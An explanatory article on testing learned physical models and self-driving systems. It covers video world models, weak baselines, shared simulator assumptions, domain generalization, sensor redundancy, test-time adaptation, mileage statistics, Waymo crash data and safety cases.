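Video generators predict images instead of coordinates, and developers increasingly propose them as simulators of the physical world. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained generators on simulations of simple shapes moving and colliding under classical mechanics. The generators were accurate within the range of their training examples. Larger models and datasets improved results on new combinations of familiar conditions, but did not make the generators accurate for values outside the training range. For those values, the generators tended to copy the most similar training example, matching by colour more than by size or speed.

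That study is two years old, but the survey *World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about current generators. They reproduce patterns such as falling objects and flowing liquids, but nothing forces them to obey physical laws.

Tests of video models often check physics only coarsely. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video a pass or fail on five points, such as whether objects float or pass through each other. A ball that falls at half the correct acceleration doesn't float, so it could pass. After one second it would have fallen 2.5 metres instead of 4.9, an error that would make a simulator useless for measuring braking distances. The benchmark also describes Newton's first law as meaning that objects don't move without external forces, although the law allows steady motion without any force.

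Text prompts complicate the evidence further. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a video simply because the text prompt described the fall. Developers can test for this by removing the description, as in the input-removal check for driving models, or by asking for an outcome that physics forbids.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

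Learned models can also appear better than they are when researchers compare them with poor alternatives. Engineers simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and speed change across space and time. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve such equations for fluids. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline for the comparison. McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread signs that researchers underreport negative results.

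In an invented example, a standard solver takes 512 seconds on a 256 by 256 grid. Halving the number of cells along each side leaves a quarter as many cells and allows time steps twice as long, so the work falls by a factor of eight. After three halvings, the grid is 32 by 32 and the solver takes one second. A learned model takes two seconds and is about as accurate as the solver on this coarse grid. Its developers could advertise it as 256 times faster than the standard solver, although it is half as fast as the solver at similar accuracy.

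An engineer would need to compare the 60 learned methods in the review with a better baseline before relying on claims that they are superior. Some of the methods might still outperform it.

### Simulators that share the system's assumptions

Driving simulators are physical models too, and developers use them to test situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage on a road. Some, such as CARLA, use hand-built scenes. Others redraw recorded drives from new viewpoints. Still others use a learned world model, which generates the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's actions.

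A simulator cannot expose an assumption that it shares with the system under test. A simulator whose pedestrians cross only at crosswalks would not have revealed that the software ATG used in Tempe failed to account for people crossing elsewhere. If all the simulated roads are flat, a detector that assumes flat ground when it calculates distance from its camera's height will appear accurate. Learned simulators are more likely to share assumptions with the system under test. If a company trains its driving system and its world model on recordings from the same cars, both learn from the same camera positions and cities, and both lack examples of the same events.

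Labels can create a less obvious overlap between a simulator and the system it tests. Suppose software rebuilds a recorded street by placing a simulated pedestrian wherever the company's detector found a real one. Anyone the detector missed will be absent from the simulation, so the system will pass a test it should fail. The team can avoid this by using human labels or a different sensor to rebuild the scene. It can also mark which conditions in the register of assumptions the simulator can violate. The other conditions need a test on a track or a road.

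Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with reality at several levels. For the sensors, they recreate a measured scene and run the same detector on the real and simulated images. For the vehicle, they compare simulated braking distances and steering response with track measurements. For traffic, they compare quantities such as the gaps between cars and how often drivers give way. They also run the complete system through the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator, and compare the outcomes.

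Overall failure rates are not enough for this last comparison. Suppose the system is tested on the same 100 scenarios on the track and in the simulator, and fails 10 in each. The rates match, but if only two scenarios fail in both, the simulator missed eight of the ten real failures. Picking ten scenarios at random would have found one of the ten real failures on average. Even a simulator that passes this check is valid only for the kinds of conditions that the engineers compared, so agreement in dry weather is little evidence of agreement in rain.

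An improvement in simulation also needs to be confirmed on real data. CHARM3R's gains at new camera heights almost vanished when Kumar and colleagues moved from CARLA to real images, which differed in many ways besides camera height. That study tested detection, not how a car drives.

### A test recipe

A team can apply the following four tests to any learned physical model, whether it predicts storms, fluid flow or the motion of an object pushed by a robot.

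1. **Withhold the extremes.** Remove the strongest cases everywhere in the training data, and train a second model with an equal number of ordinary cases removed. Test both on the withheld extremes. For a robot that pushes boxes, the team might train on boxes up to 2 kilograms and test on boxes of 3 to 5. Retraining can be expensive: the 25 FourCastNet networks took about a week each on four processors, or 700 processor-days in all. A cheaper option is to create new extremes for an existing model. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona and obtained a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure over 20 hPa lower. A storm made this way depends on the model that produced it, so the team should rerun the altered conditions in an independent numerical model.

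2. **Check conserved quantities.** In an isolated system, totals such as mass and energy must stay constant. In an open one, the change must equal what enters minus what leaves. For a planet orbiting a fixed sun, the energy per unit of mass, *v*²/2 − *GM*/*r*, should not change, where *v* is the planet's speed, *r* its distance from the sun, *M* the sun's mass and *G* the gravitational constant. The team should run long forecasts, because a quantity that grows by 0.1% per step is 10.5% too large after 100 steps. Passing is not sufficient, since a planet in the wrong place on the right orbit still has the right energy. The team can add balances between variables, such as the one between wind and pressure in a cyclone.

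3. **Compare with a strong numerical baseline.** Use a current and well-tuned method, and compare speed at equal accuracy or accuracy at equal running time. Both methods should produce the same kind of forecast, either single or probabilistic, and the baseline should include any routine correction that its users apply. Score the extremes separately, against direct measurements where possible, and repeat the comparison with a second reference dataset. If the ranking changes, report both results.

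4. **Vary the initial data.** Start many forecasts from slightly different states that are all consistent with the observations. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) applies random changes of this kind to a single hurricane. Sun and colleagues used 51 starting states per storm, although they shrank ECMWF's estimated variations to a tenth of their size, so the true uncertainty may have been larger. If the real outcome lies outside all the forecasts again and again, errors of that size in the starting state don't explain the misses. The team should also start the model from the live data that it will receive in service, which won't include observations from the next nine hours.

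## Choosing a remedy

When a test shows that an assumption fails, the team can collect more varied data, artificially alter its existing data, add a sensor, let the model adapt while it drives, or stop using the system where it fails. Each remedy removes one assumption and adds another, which then needs its own row in the register.

| Remedy | Assumption it removes | Assumption it adds | Main cost |
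|---|---|---|---|
| More varied data | New conditions resemble the old recordings | The new recordings cover what matters, with correct labels | Recording and labelling |
| Augmentation | A feature such as brightness keeps its usual values | The artificial change is realistic and leaves the correct answer the same | Computing time, and sometimes a useful feature |
| Added sensor | One sensor always delivers usable data | The sensors don't fail together, and the software knows which to trust | Hardware, calibration and timing |
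| Adaptation during use | The model as trained suits all later conditions | The signal that guides the changes is correct | The version on the road is no longer the one the team tested |
| Narrower operation | The system copes with the excluded condition | Someone or something recognises the condition in time | Lost service |

### The Ben-David bound

A result from learning theory, named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, shows why none of these remedies is free of assumptions. For a classifier trained on a source distribution *P* and used on a target distribution *Q*,

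target error ≤ source error + divergence + *λ*

The divergence measures the difference between *P* and *Q* for a given kind of model. Any two models of that kind disagree at some rate on *P* and at some rate on *Q*, and the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The last term, *λ*, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of that kind can achieve. If the source error is 3%, the divergence 10% and *λ* 2%, the target error is at most 15%.

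A team can estimate the source error from held-out data. It can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images, because checking whether two models disagree doesn't require labels. But *λ* includes an error rate on the target, which does require target labels. If the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the divergence is zero. Every prediction that was right is now wrong, and vice versa, so any model's source and target errors add up to 100%. *λ* is therefore 100%, and the bound allows a target error of 100%. A team with enough target labels to estimate *λ* could measure its model's target error directly and would not need the bound.

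For large neural networks the bound often guarantees nothing, because such flexible models can make the same predictions on familiar images but different ones on most new images. It still helps show what a remedy changes. A remedy can move *P* towards *Q* by adding more varied data, or *Q* towards *P* by restricting the conditions in which the system operates. Some training methods instead make the network's internal features look alike across sources of data. This reduces the divergence between the features, but it can raise *λ*. For example, a network that produced the same features for every image would have zero divergence but could not distinguish a pedestrian from an empty road.

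### Special training methods

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each made up of several domains. A domain is a group of images that share an origin, such as a drawing style or a camera location. DomainBed trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and tests on the one left out. The researchers tuned every method equally and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

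| Method | Approach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Pools all domains | 67.0% |
| CORAL | Matches the average and spread of features across domains | 67.2% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images from different domains | 67.1% |
| IRM | Seeks features for which one classifier is best in every domain | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5% |

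No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from weak baselines, as in fluid simulation.

In one dataset of coloured digits, the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. When the researchers chose the settings using data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they chose them using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could reduce the reliance on colour, but only with settings that a team without labelled target data would not have found.

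Later work has mostly agreed that ordinary training is hard to beat. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) list several studies that found this, including one from 2025 in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. They also explain that other methods should beat it under concept shift, where no single classifier can be right in every domain, as one can in the usual image benchmarks. For example, a round sign reading "50" means kilometres per hour in France and miles per hour in Britain, so a model given only the sign must be wrong in one country, while a model also given the country can be right in both. Zhu and colleagues prove that such information about the domain reduces the error by at most the share of cases in which it changes the best answer.

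Some newer papers report larger gains. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the best method scores 87.3% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% on PACS with ordinary training, so a weaker baseline may explain over half of the gain. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a lead of over 2 points on PACS with the pretrained part of the network frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, their method scored 95.0% and ordinary training scored 95.1%.

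Many recent methods start from CLIP or a similar model, which makes it hard to tell what the methods themselves contribute. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, sorted test images by how well such a model matched them to the correct label before any further training. All the methods did poorly on the badly matched images, and the newest did no better there than older ones. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the standard benchmarks may now be too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because the pretraining data contained similar images.

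### More data and augmentation

The evidence for varied data is stronger. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input. One task was to recognise actions in video and sound from three kitchens. With ordinary training, models trained in one kitchen were 51.3% accurate in another, and models trained in two kitchens were 59.8% accurate in the third. The best specialised method raised the latter figure to 64.9%. This gain was smaller than the gain from adding a second kitchen, although the second kitchen also increased the amount of data. Models trained in the test kitchen were 71.1% accurate.

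Dong and colleagues call the gains from special methods marginal, though the best one improved results by 8.3 points when diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound. The method that did best on the kitchen recordings came last on the motor data, so a team can't choose a method based on someone else's benchmark.

Broad training data also has to cover the task. On videos of actions by people, animals and cartoon characters, a large version of CLIP scored 91.1% without training on that dataset, compared with 71.0% for the best specialized method. On the kitchen actions, the best of five pretrained models scored only 39.7%.

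A little data from the target setting can help more than a clever method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would simply collect some labelled cartoons. In the lidar study, ten labelled American scenes helped the German-trained detector more than stretching the German cars did. Data on rare conditions takes longer to collect. If a test driver meets a stopped car in low sun once every 20 hours, collecting the 300 encounters in the data specification would take 6,000 hours of driving.

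Augmentation avoids that cost by altering recordings the team already has. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as removing features, because a model trained on randomly recoloured images learns to ignore colour. This helps if colour was a shortcut and harms if the task needs it. DomainBed's own augmentations would be risky in a car:

- Recolouring can hide whether a traffic light is red.
- Mirroring an image puts traffic on the wrong side of the road.
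- Cropping and resizing change the apparent focal length, which makes distances wrong unless the software also updates the camera's intrinsics.

A team that augments its training data has to check that each change to an image either leaves the correct label the same or comes with a matching change to the label. It also needs real recordings to confirm the benefit, because robustness to artificial changes often doesn't carry over to natural ones.

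### Cameras alone or several sensors

No training method can recover a car that fog has completely hidden from the camera. Developers disagree about whether the answer is another sensor.

Tesla stopped using radar in Full Self-Driving in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two arguments that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made at the time. He wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution.

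An extra sensor can make a system worse. Suppose a camera and a radar measure the distance to a car with typical errors of 1 metre and 5 metres, and the errors are independent. The best weighted average gives the camera 25/26 of the weight and has a typical error of 0.98 metres. If the software wrongly treats the two as equally accurate, it gives the radar too much weight, and the typical error rises to √(1² + 5²)/2, or about 2.5 metres, which is worse than using the camera alone. Musk's claim may have been true of Tesla's system in 2021, but the quoted post gives no measurements and doesn't show that better software would have had the same problem.

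His comparison with human drivers supports the view that vision can be enough in conditions where people drive well. It provides little evidence about thick fog, where people also have to slow down. It also depends on the cameras and the network matching human eyes and brains closely enough.

Developers who combine cameras with radar and lidar argue that these sensors fail in different conditions. Jalopnik makes the same argument and questions why a car should be limited to human senses when it could have better ones. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 60% of stopped cars and a radar misses 5%. If the misses are independent and the system brakes when either sensor detects a car, it misses 3%. But it also brakes when either sensor is wrongly triggered, which causes more false alarms. ATG programmed the one-second pause before braking in Tempe because it feared false alarms.

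As the fog calculation showed, fog weakens a lidar's reflections even more than a camera's contrast, so Jalopnik goes too far in claiming that low visibility has little effect on lidar. A lidar still helps a camera in darkness, but the two are poor substitutes for each other in fog, where radar is the better complement.

The RoboDriveVLM results favour using more sensors, because the version with cameras, lidar and radar lost much less accuracy in simulated fog than the camera-only one. But the researchers applied the fog to the images and lidar scans, so the radar may have had an unrealistic advantage. NHTSA's investigation of crashes in reduced visibility concerns a camera-only system, but it can't show how the same cars would have performed with radar.

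### Removing a sensor to test redundancy

Two sensors provide redundancy only if the system still works when either one fails. Dong and colleagues tested this on videos of people, animals and cartoon characters, using models trained on both pictures and sound.

| Change during the test | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Wind noise in the sound | −0.8 to −4.2 for all methods but one |
| Out-of-focus video | −8.0 to −12.8 |
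| No sound | −0.3 to −3.2 |
| No video | −36.5 to −43.9 |

The models took both video and sound as inputs but depended almost entirely on video. Sound could not replace video, partly because it contains less information about these actions. When the test videos showed people, most models did better without the sound. Randomly removing inputs during training reduced the drop in performance when an input was missing.

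Adding optical flow, the apparent motion between video frames, as an input also had mixed effects. With ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 59.8% to 63.0% in the kitchens but lowered it from 68.9% to 67.9% on the other videos. This supports Tesla's general point that more inputs can hurt, but it is weaker evidence about radar, because software computes optical flow from the same video, while radar makes a separate measurement.

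None of these models drives a car, so the percentages don't apply to driving, but a driving team can run the same experiment. It should switch off each sensor in turn, both in clear air and in the conditions where that sensor is supposed to help. If radar is the backup for the motorway camera in fog, the system has to detect a stopped car from 110 metres with the camera off. The team can't test this by only comparing the full system with a camera-only one, because that comparison just shows whether radar adds accuracy.

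The team should also look for causes that disable both sensors. Slush can cover a camera and a radar on the same bumper, and a wrong clock can misalign the data from every sensor. Each added sensor also has its own tolerances for position, direction and delay, which the workshop has to maintain.

### Adapting while driving

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, with no labels. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, the study that also tested a Boston-trained planner in Singapore, introduces a method called P²-TTA. For each new frame, it takes these steps:

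1. It measures how uncertain the perception outputs are. For an output probability *q*, the uncertainty is −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1.
2. It reruns the plan from the previous frame and measures how far the position planned for the present moment lies from the car's actual position.
3. It adds the two quantities and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the sum.
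4. It keeps each adjusted number within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values.
5. It accepts the change only if the error in step 2 has fallen. Otherwise it restores the previous values.

The method adjusts only some of the numbers that scale and shift signals between layers. The paper reports that these make up 0.11% of the model on average, but its own counts give about 0.01%. Each update takes an average of 20 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

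The researchers report a recovery rate, the share of the lost score that adaptation regains:

recovery rate = (degraded error − adapted error) / (degraded error − clean error)

For the planner UniAD, severe image noise raised the path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25. Adaptation therefore removed 0.13 of the added 0.44 metres, a recovery rate of about 30%. Across six planners on nuScenes, the recovery rate averaged 36.4% for path error and 30.0% for collisions. The path error average includes a rate of 94.8% for one planner whose error had risen by only 0.02 metres. The other five averaged 24.7%.

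UniAD's results also show why the method needs both measurements and the acceptance check.

| Version | Path error recovered | Collisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Planned position only | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Both, without the acceptance check | 21.5% | −1.5% |

A negative value means that adaptation made things worse. Given the same two measurements, the other adaptation methods recovered at most 15.8% of the path error and 32.8% of the collisions, and none of them reached both figures.

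Step 2 is unusually informative in the nuScenes test because a human drove the recorded car, so its actual position shows the planner where a competent driver went. In normal use, the car follows its own plan, so if it carries out a bad plan accurately, the planned and actual positions agree and step 2 finds no error. NAVSIM, a second benchmark, also supplies recorded positions but allows only one update per scene. The method recovered 9.3% of the lost score on average in NAVSIM, or 5.9% without one planner that had lost only a single point.

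The most relevant test is therefore the simulation in which the car follows its own plans. Driving scores improved for all five planners, and routes with a collision fell from seven to four for one planner and from four to three for another. For a third, eight of ten routes still ended in a collision, compared with two under clean conditions. Ten routes are too few for firm conclusions. Also, where the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score.

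Adaptation also depends on accurate estimates of the car's own motion. With position errors of about 4 metres and direction errors of 10 degrees, it recovered none of UniAD's lost path accuracy. In the three planners that the researchers followed through a scene, adaptation brought no improvement in the first five frames. At nuScenes' rate of two frames per second, a car at 120 km/h would travel about 80 metres into a fog bank before the method helped.

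Another drawback is that the model changes after the team has tested it. The limit in step 4 applies to a moving average, so small changes can accumulate until the next reset. A cautious team could record the adapted versions, rerun its fixed tests on them and reset the model often.

### Restricting operation

A team can also leave the model unchanged and exclude the condition from the operational design domain, as Waymo has done with flooded roads. This is the sound choice when the failure is dangerous, no other remedy yet has good evidence, and the system or its operator can recognise the condition early enough to avoid it.

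The last requirement rules out many restrictions. An operator can keep cars in the depot when heavy snow is forecast. But nobody can exclude children from city streets or predict which pedestrian will cross mid-block, so the team has to improve the system or not operate there. Some restrictions also create new hazards. A car that stops in its lane when it meets fog may be hit from behind, so the team needs a safe way for the car to leave the road as well as a rule for when it should.

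A partial restriction is often less disruptive than a full one. With 60 metres of visibility, the motorway car can continue at 86 km/h, so a 50-kilometre trip takes 35 minutes instead of 25. Closing the service would cancel the trip, and the passenger might then drive through the same fog and still be at risk.

The share of operating hours lost to a weather restriction can understate the share of trips lost. If heavy rain falls during 5% of operating hours, a fleet that stops for it may lose more than 5% of its trips, because more people want a ride in the rain. The fleet also collects no data in conditions it avoids, such as fog. To lift the restriction later, the team has to pay for separate test drives in those conditions, with a trained driver ready to take over.

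## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

After the tests and repairs, someone has to decide whether the car may carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Corruption tests and slice scores cover only conditions that someone thought to list. Driving on public roads also exposes the car to conditions nobody listed, about as often as they occur there. A long record without serious harm therefore puts an upper limit on how often unlisted conditions cause such harm. But the record doesn't identify those conditions, and the limit applies only to the software, roads and weather in the record.

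### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how long such a record has to be. If a car has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than *F*, *n* must be so large that a car with rate *F* would get through without a death only 5% of the time:

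(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do that. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate this low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

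The calculation assumes that *F* stays the same throughout, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, split evenly across five successive software versions. The current version's 55 million miles alone rule out only rates above 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the benchmark. To count the earlier miles too, the team needs to show that the updates made nothing worse, for example by rerunning recorded drives, and add this assumption to the register.

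Expanding to a new city weakens the evidence from total mileage in the same way. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, close to the total in the calculation, but only 8.6 million of them were in Atlanta. Even if nobody had died there, those miles alone would rule out only rates above 35 deaths per 100 million miles.

### Estimating what the log has missed

A fleet's log can also give an idea of how much remains unseen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of event types that appear exactly once:

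chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once / all events

If a log has 10,000 events and 400 of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 4%. If you removed one event at random and treated it as the next event, its type would be missing from the rest of the log 4% of the time, because 400 of the 10,000 events have a type that appears only once.

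The estimate holds only if the future resembles the log, so the team can't use a log from Phoenix to predict how often cars in a snowy city will meet something new. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its events. More events will look new if a mattress and a ladder are separate types than if both count as "object on the road". The log may also omit events that the car failed to notice. The 4% is the chance of meeting something new, which may be harmless.

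### Can developers fix surprises one at a time?

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that there may be too many rare surprises to find and fix one by one. Koopman (2018) compares two fleets that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
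| Kinds seen during testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Far more, if all the fixes work | 1.01 million |

Both fleets log about 1,000 surprises, but they differ in their Good-Turing estimate, which depends on how many kinds of surprise appear exactly once. Fleet A's log has almost no such kinds, while they account for about 99% of Fleet B's surprises. The post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a distribution like Fleet B's could make it impossible to reach safety by driving and fixing each failure.

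Koopman's figures are hypothetical, and a car doesn't need a separate fix for each surprise if it slows down for anything it can't identify. Waymo reports that its fleet has 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles from all causes, so surprises can't cause injury crashes more often than that on the roads where it operates.

This is good evidence about how often surprises have led to injuries so far, but weaker evidence about the driving software alone, because Waymo's cars can get help from people at a remote centre. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of handling rare cases but wants developers to take its effectiveness more seriously. A fleet that grows faster than its remote staff, or needs help in many places at once, may not keep the same safety record.

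### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and most other companies release little or none, so the best evidence on driverless crash rates is about Waymo. Two of the studies below, both by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, have passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 (peer-reviewed) | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
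| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 (peer-reviewed) | 56.7 million | Human crash rates for 11 crash types | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026 (preprint) | 50.0 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo's website (company figures) | 271.3 million | Police reports, adjusted for location and, for injuries, unreported crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
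| Waymo's insurance study (company figures) | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 92% fewer bodily-injury claims, 88% fewer property-damage claims |

The 2024 figures come from Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*; the 2025 figures come from Waymo's summary of the paper; and the insurance figures come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Injury claims were 90% lower than for newer cars with driver-assistance features. The five rows cover many of the same miles, so they are not independent confirmations.

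The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, provides the most independent check. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Because these included incidents far too minor for most people to report to the police, three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 22% of 736 incidents, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no human driver.

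Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The uncertainty range for this 68% reduction is 60% to 75%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there in 0.56 million miles. With so few crashes, its true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

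The study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would average 1.1 over 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of having none.

About half of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Driverless crashes injure someone less often than crashes with human drivers, and Jang estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that difference, using crashes from every company that files federal reports. Empty cars don't explain the 68% reduction, though, because that figure includes crashes without injuries.

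The choice of comparison group matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's website uses 6.71. In Phoenix, the figures are 1.33 and 1.95, and Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries accounts for nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, the same adjustment raises 1.27 only to about 1.87. Location probably explains much of the remaining gap, since the IIHS figure of 1.27 covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 is about half of even the lower human rate, although the two figures cover different periods.

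There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, but the size of the reduction is less certain. The human drivers in these comparisons include drunk and distracted ones, so a lower crash rate doesn't mean the cars match a careful driver. The comparisons based on police reports also leave out freeways, and none of the results apply to other companies' cars.

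### Safe on average, dangerous in one condition

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles whatever the conditions. A driverless fleet has 1 per million in ordinary conditions but 40 per million in dense fog, which makes up 1% of its miles. Its average is 1.39 crashes per million miles, 65% below the human rate, but its passengers face ten times the human risk in fog.

The published data couldn't reveal such a failure. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a wet-road crash rate because they had no figures for miles driven on wet roads. A company that records the weather for every mile could calculate one, though it would still need many miles of driving to cover a rare condition.

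Failures in a driverless fleet can also coincide, because cars with identical software may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers vary in how they react. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman on a power cut that disables all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 still need help at the same time, perhaps when an earthquake has filled the roads with emergency vehicles.

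For these reasons, Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, treats a reduction in overall harm as a starting point. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that removing the human driver greatly widens what safety has to cover. In another paper, they list several criteria that a vehicle has to meet at once. For example, it must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently, even if its average safety is good.

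The first of these criteria requires separate figures for each group of road users. The IIHS study had only three crashes with cyclists, so the crash rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's larger dataset has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts. This is reassuring about cyclists overall, but not about cyclists in particular conditions, such as rain at night.

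The conditions are hard to meet, so a regulator that insisted on all of them might delay a fleet that would prevent injuries. One compromise is to deploy the fleet but restrict its use in fog, as with the motorway car.

### Safety cases and their assumptions

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It requires a developer to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard lists many topics the argument must address, which helps a team notice what it left out, but it sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate.

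For the motorway camera, one part of a safety case might read:

- **Claim:** The car does not hit a stopped car in fog.
- **Argument:** It needs 110 metres to stop from 120 km/h, and the camera can see that far when visibility is at least 143 metres. In thicker fog, the car slows down or hands over to the driver.
- **Evidence:** Detection tests in real fog of measured visibility, and braking tests on wet roads.
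- **Assumptions:** The car recognises when visibility falls below 143 metres, and the tyres grip well enough to brake at 6 metres per second squared.

If either assumption is false, the claim is unsupported, even if the car has never crashed. UL 4600 therefore links claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a limit that, if crossed, shows the claim is wrong. The team could count how often the car first detects a stopped vehicle from less than 110 metres away. Late detections are far more frequent than crashes, so they give an earlier warning.

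ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same approach to the AI components of road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448, the standard on triggering conditions, and requires an assurance argument that a component meets its safety requirements. It also covers datasets, from specifying what the data must contain to maintaining it, so assumptions about the training data become part of the argument.

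Neither document can ensure that a team has found every assumption. Koopman and Widen criticize industry safety standards for concentrating on identified hazards and for keeping the assumption that a person supervises the vehicle. Koopman (2024) points out that a human driver also deals with surprises and notices when conditions exceed the vehicle's limits. The safety case for a driverless car has to name who or what takes over each of these jobs.

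### What regulators require in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers have to:

- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system;
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human;
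- support this with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that the simulations are credible;
- monitor and report performance after deployment, and store safety-relevant data in the vehicle.

A competent driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The requirement for credible simulations matters because a simulator can share the assumptions of the system it tests.

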